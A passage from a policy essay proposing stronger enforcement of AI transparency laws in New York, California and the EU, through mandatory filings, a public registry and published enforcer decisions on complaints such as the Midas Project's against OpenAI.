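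A clear duty would help more than a larger fine. New York could require every employer above a certain size to file a statement, even if only to declare that it uses no covered tool. Failing to file would then be a breach that a student could prove within minutes. If an employer lied, the false statement would be on record and a former employee could expose it. California could likewise turn AB 2013's 12 topics into a form with compulsory answers, which the EU's template already requires for many of its fields.

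The statements would also need a standard place. California already requires data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to join a public registry and pay an annual fee. Its privacy agency has brought cases against brokers that failed to register. Such cases can still be costly, but the agency can show that a company is missing from its registry without searching hundreds of websites.

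None of these three laws requires an enforcer to give a monitor a reasoned answer. Confidentiality makes sense during an investigation, but an enforcer could acknowledge a complaint within a few weeks and publish a short decision when it closes the case. If California's Attorney General decided that OpenAI's reading of its framework was correct, the Midas Project could withdraw its accusation, and other developers would know how carefully to word their own rules. If the Attorney General decided it was wrong, monitors could check every other framework for the same fault.
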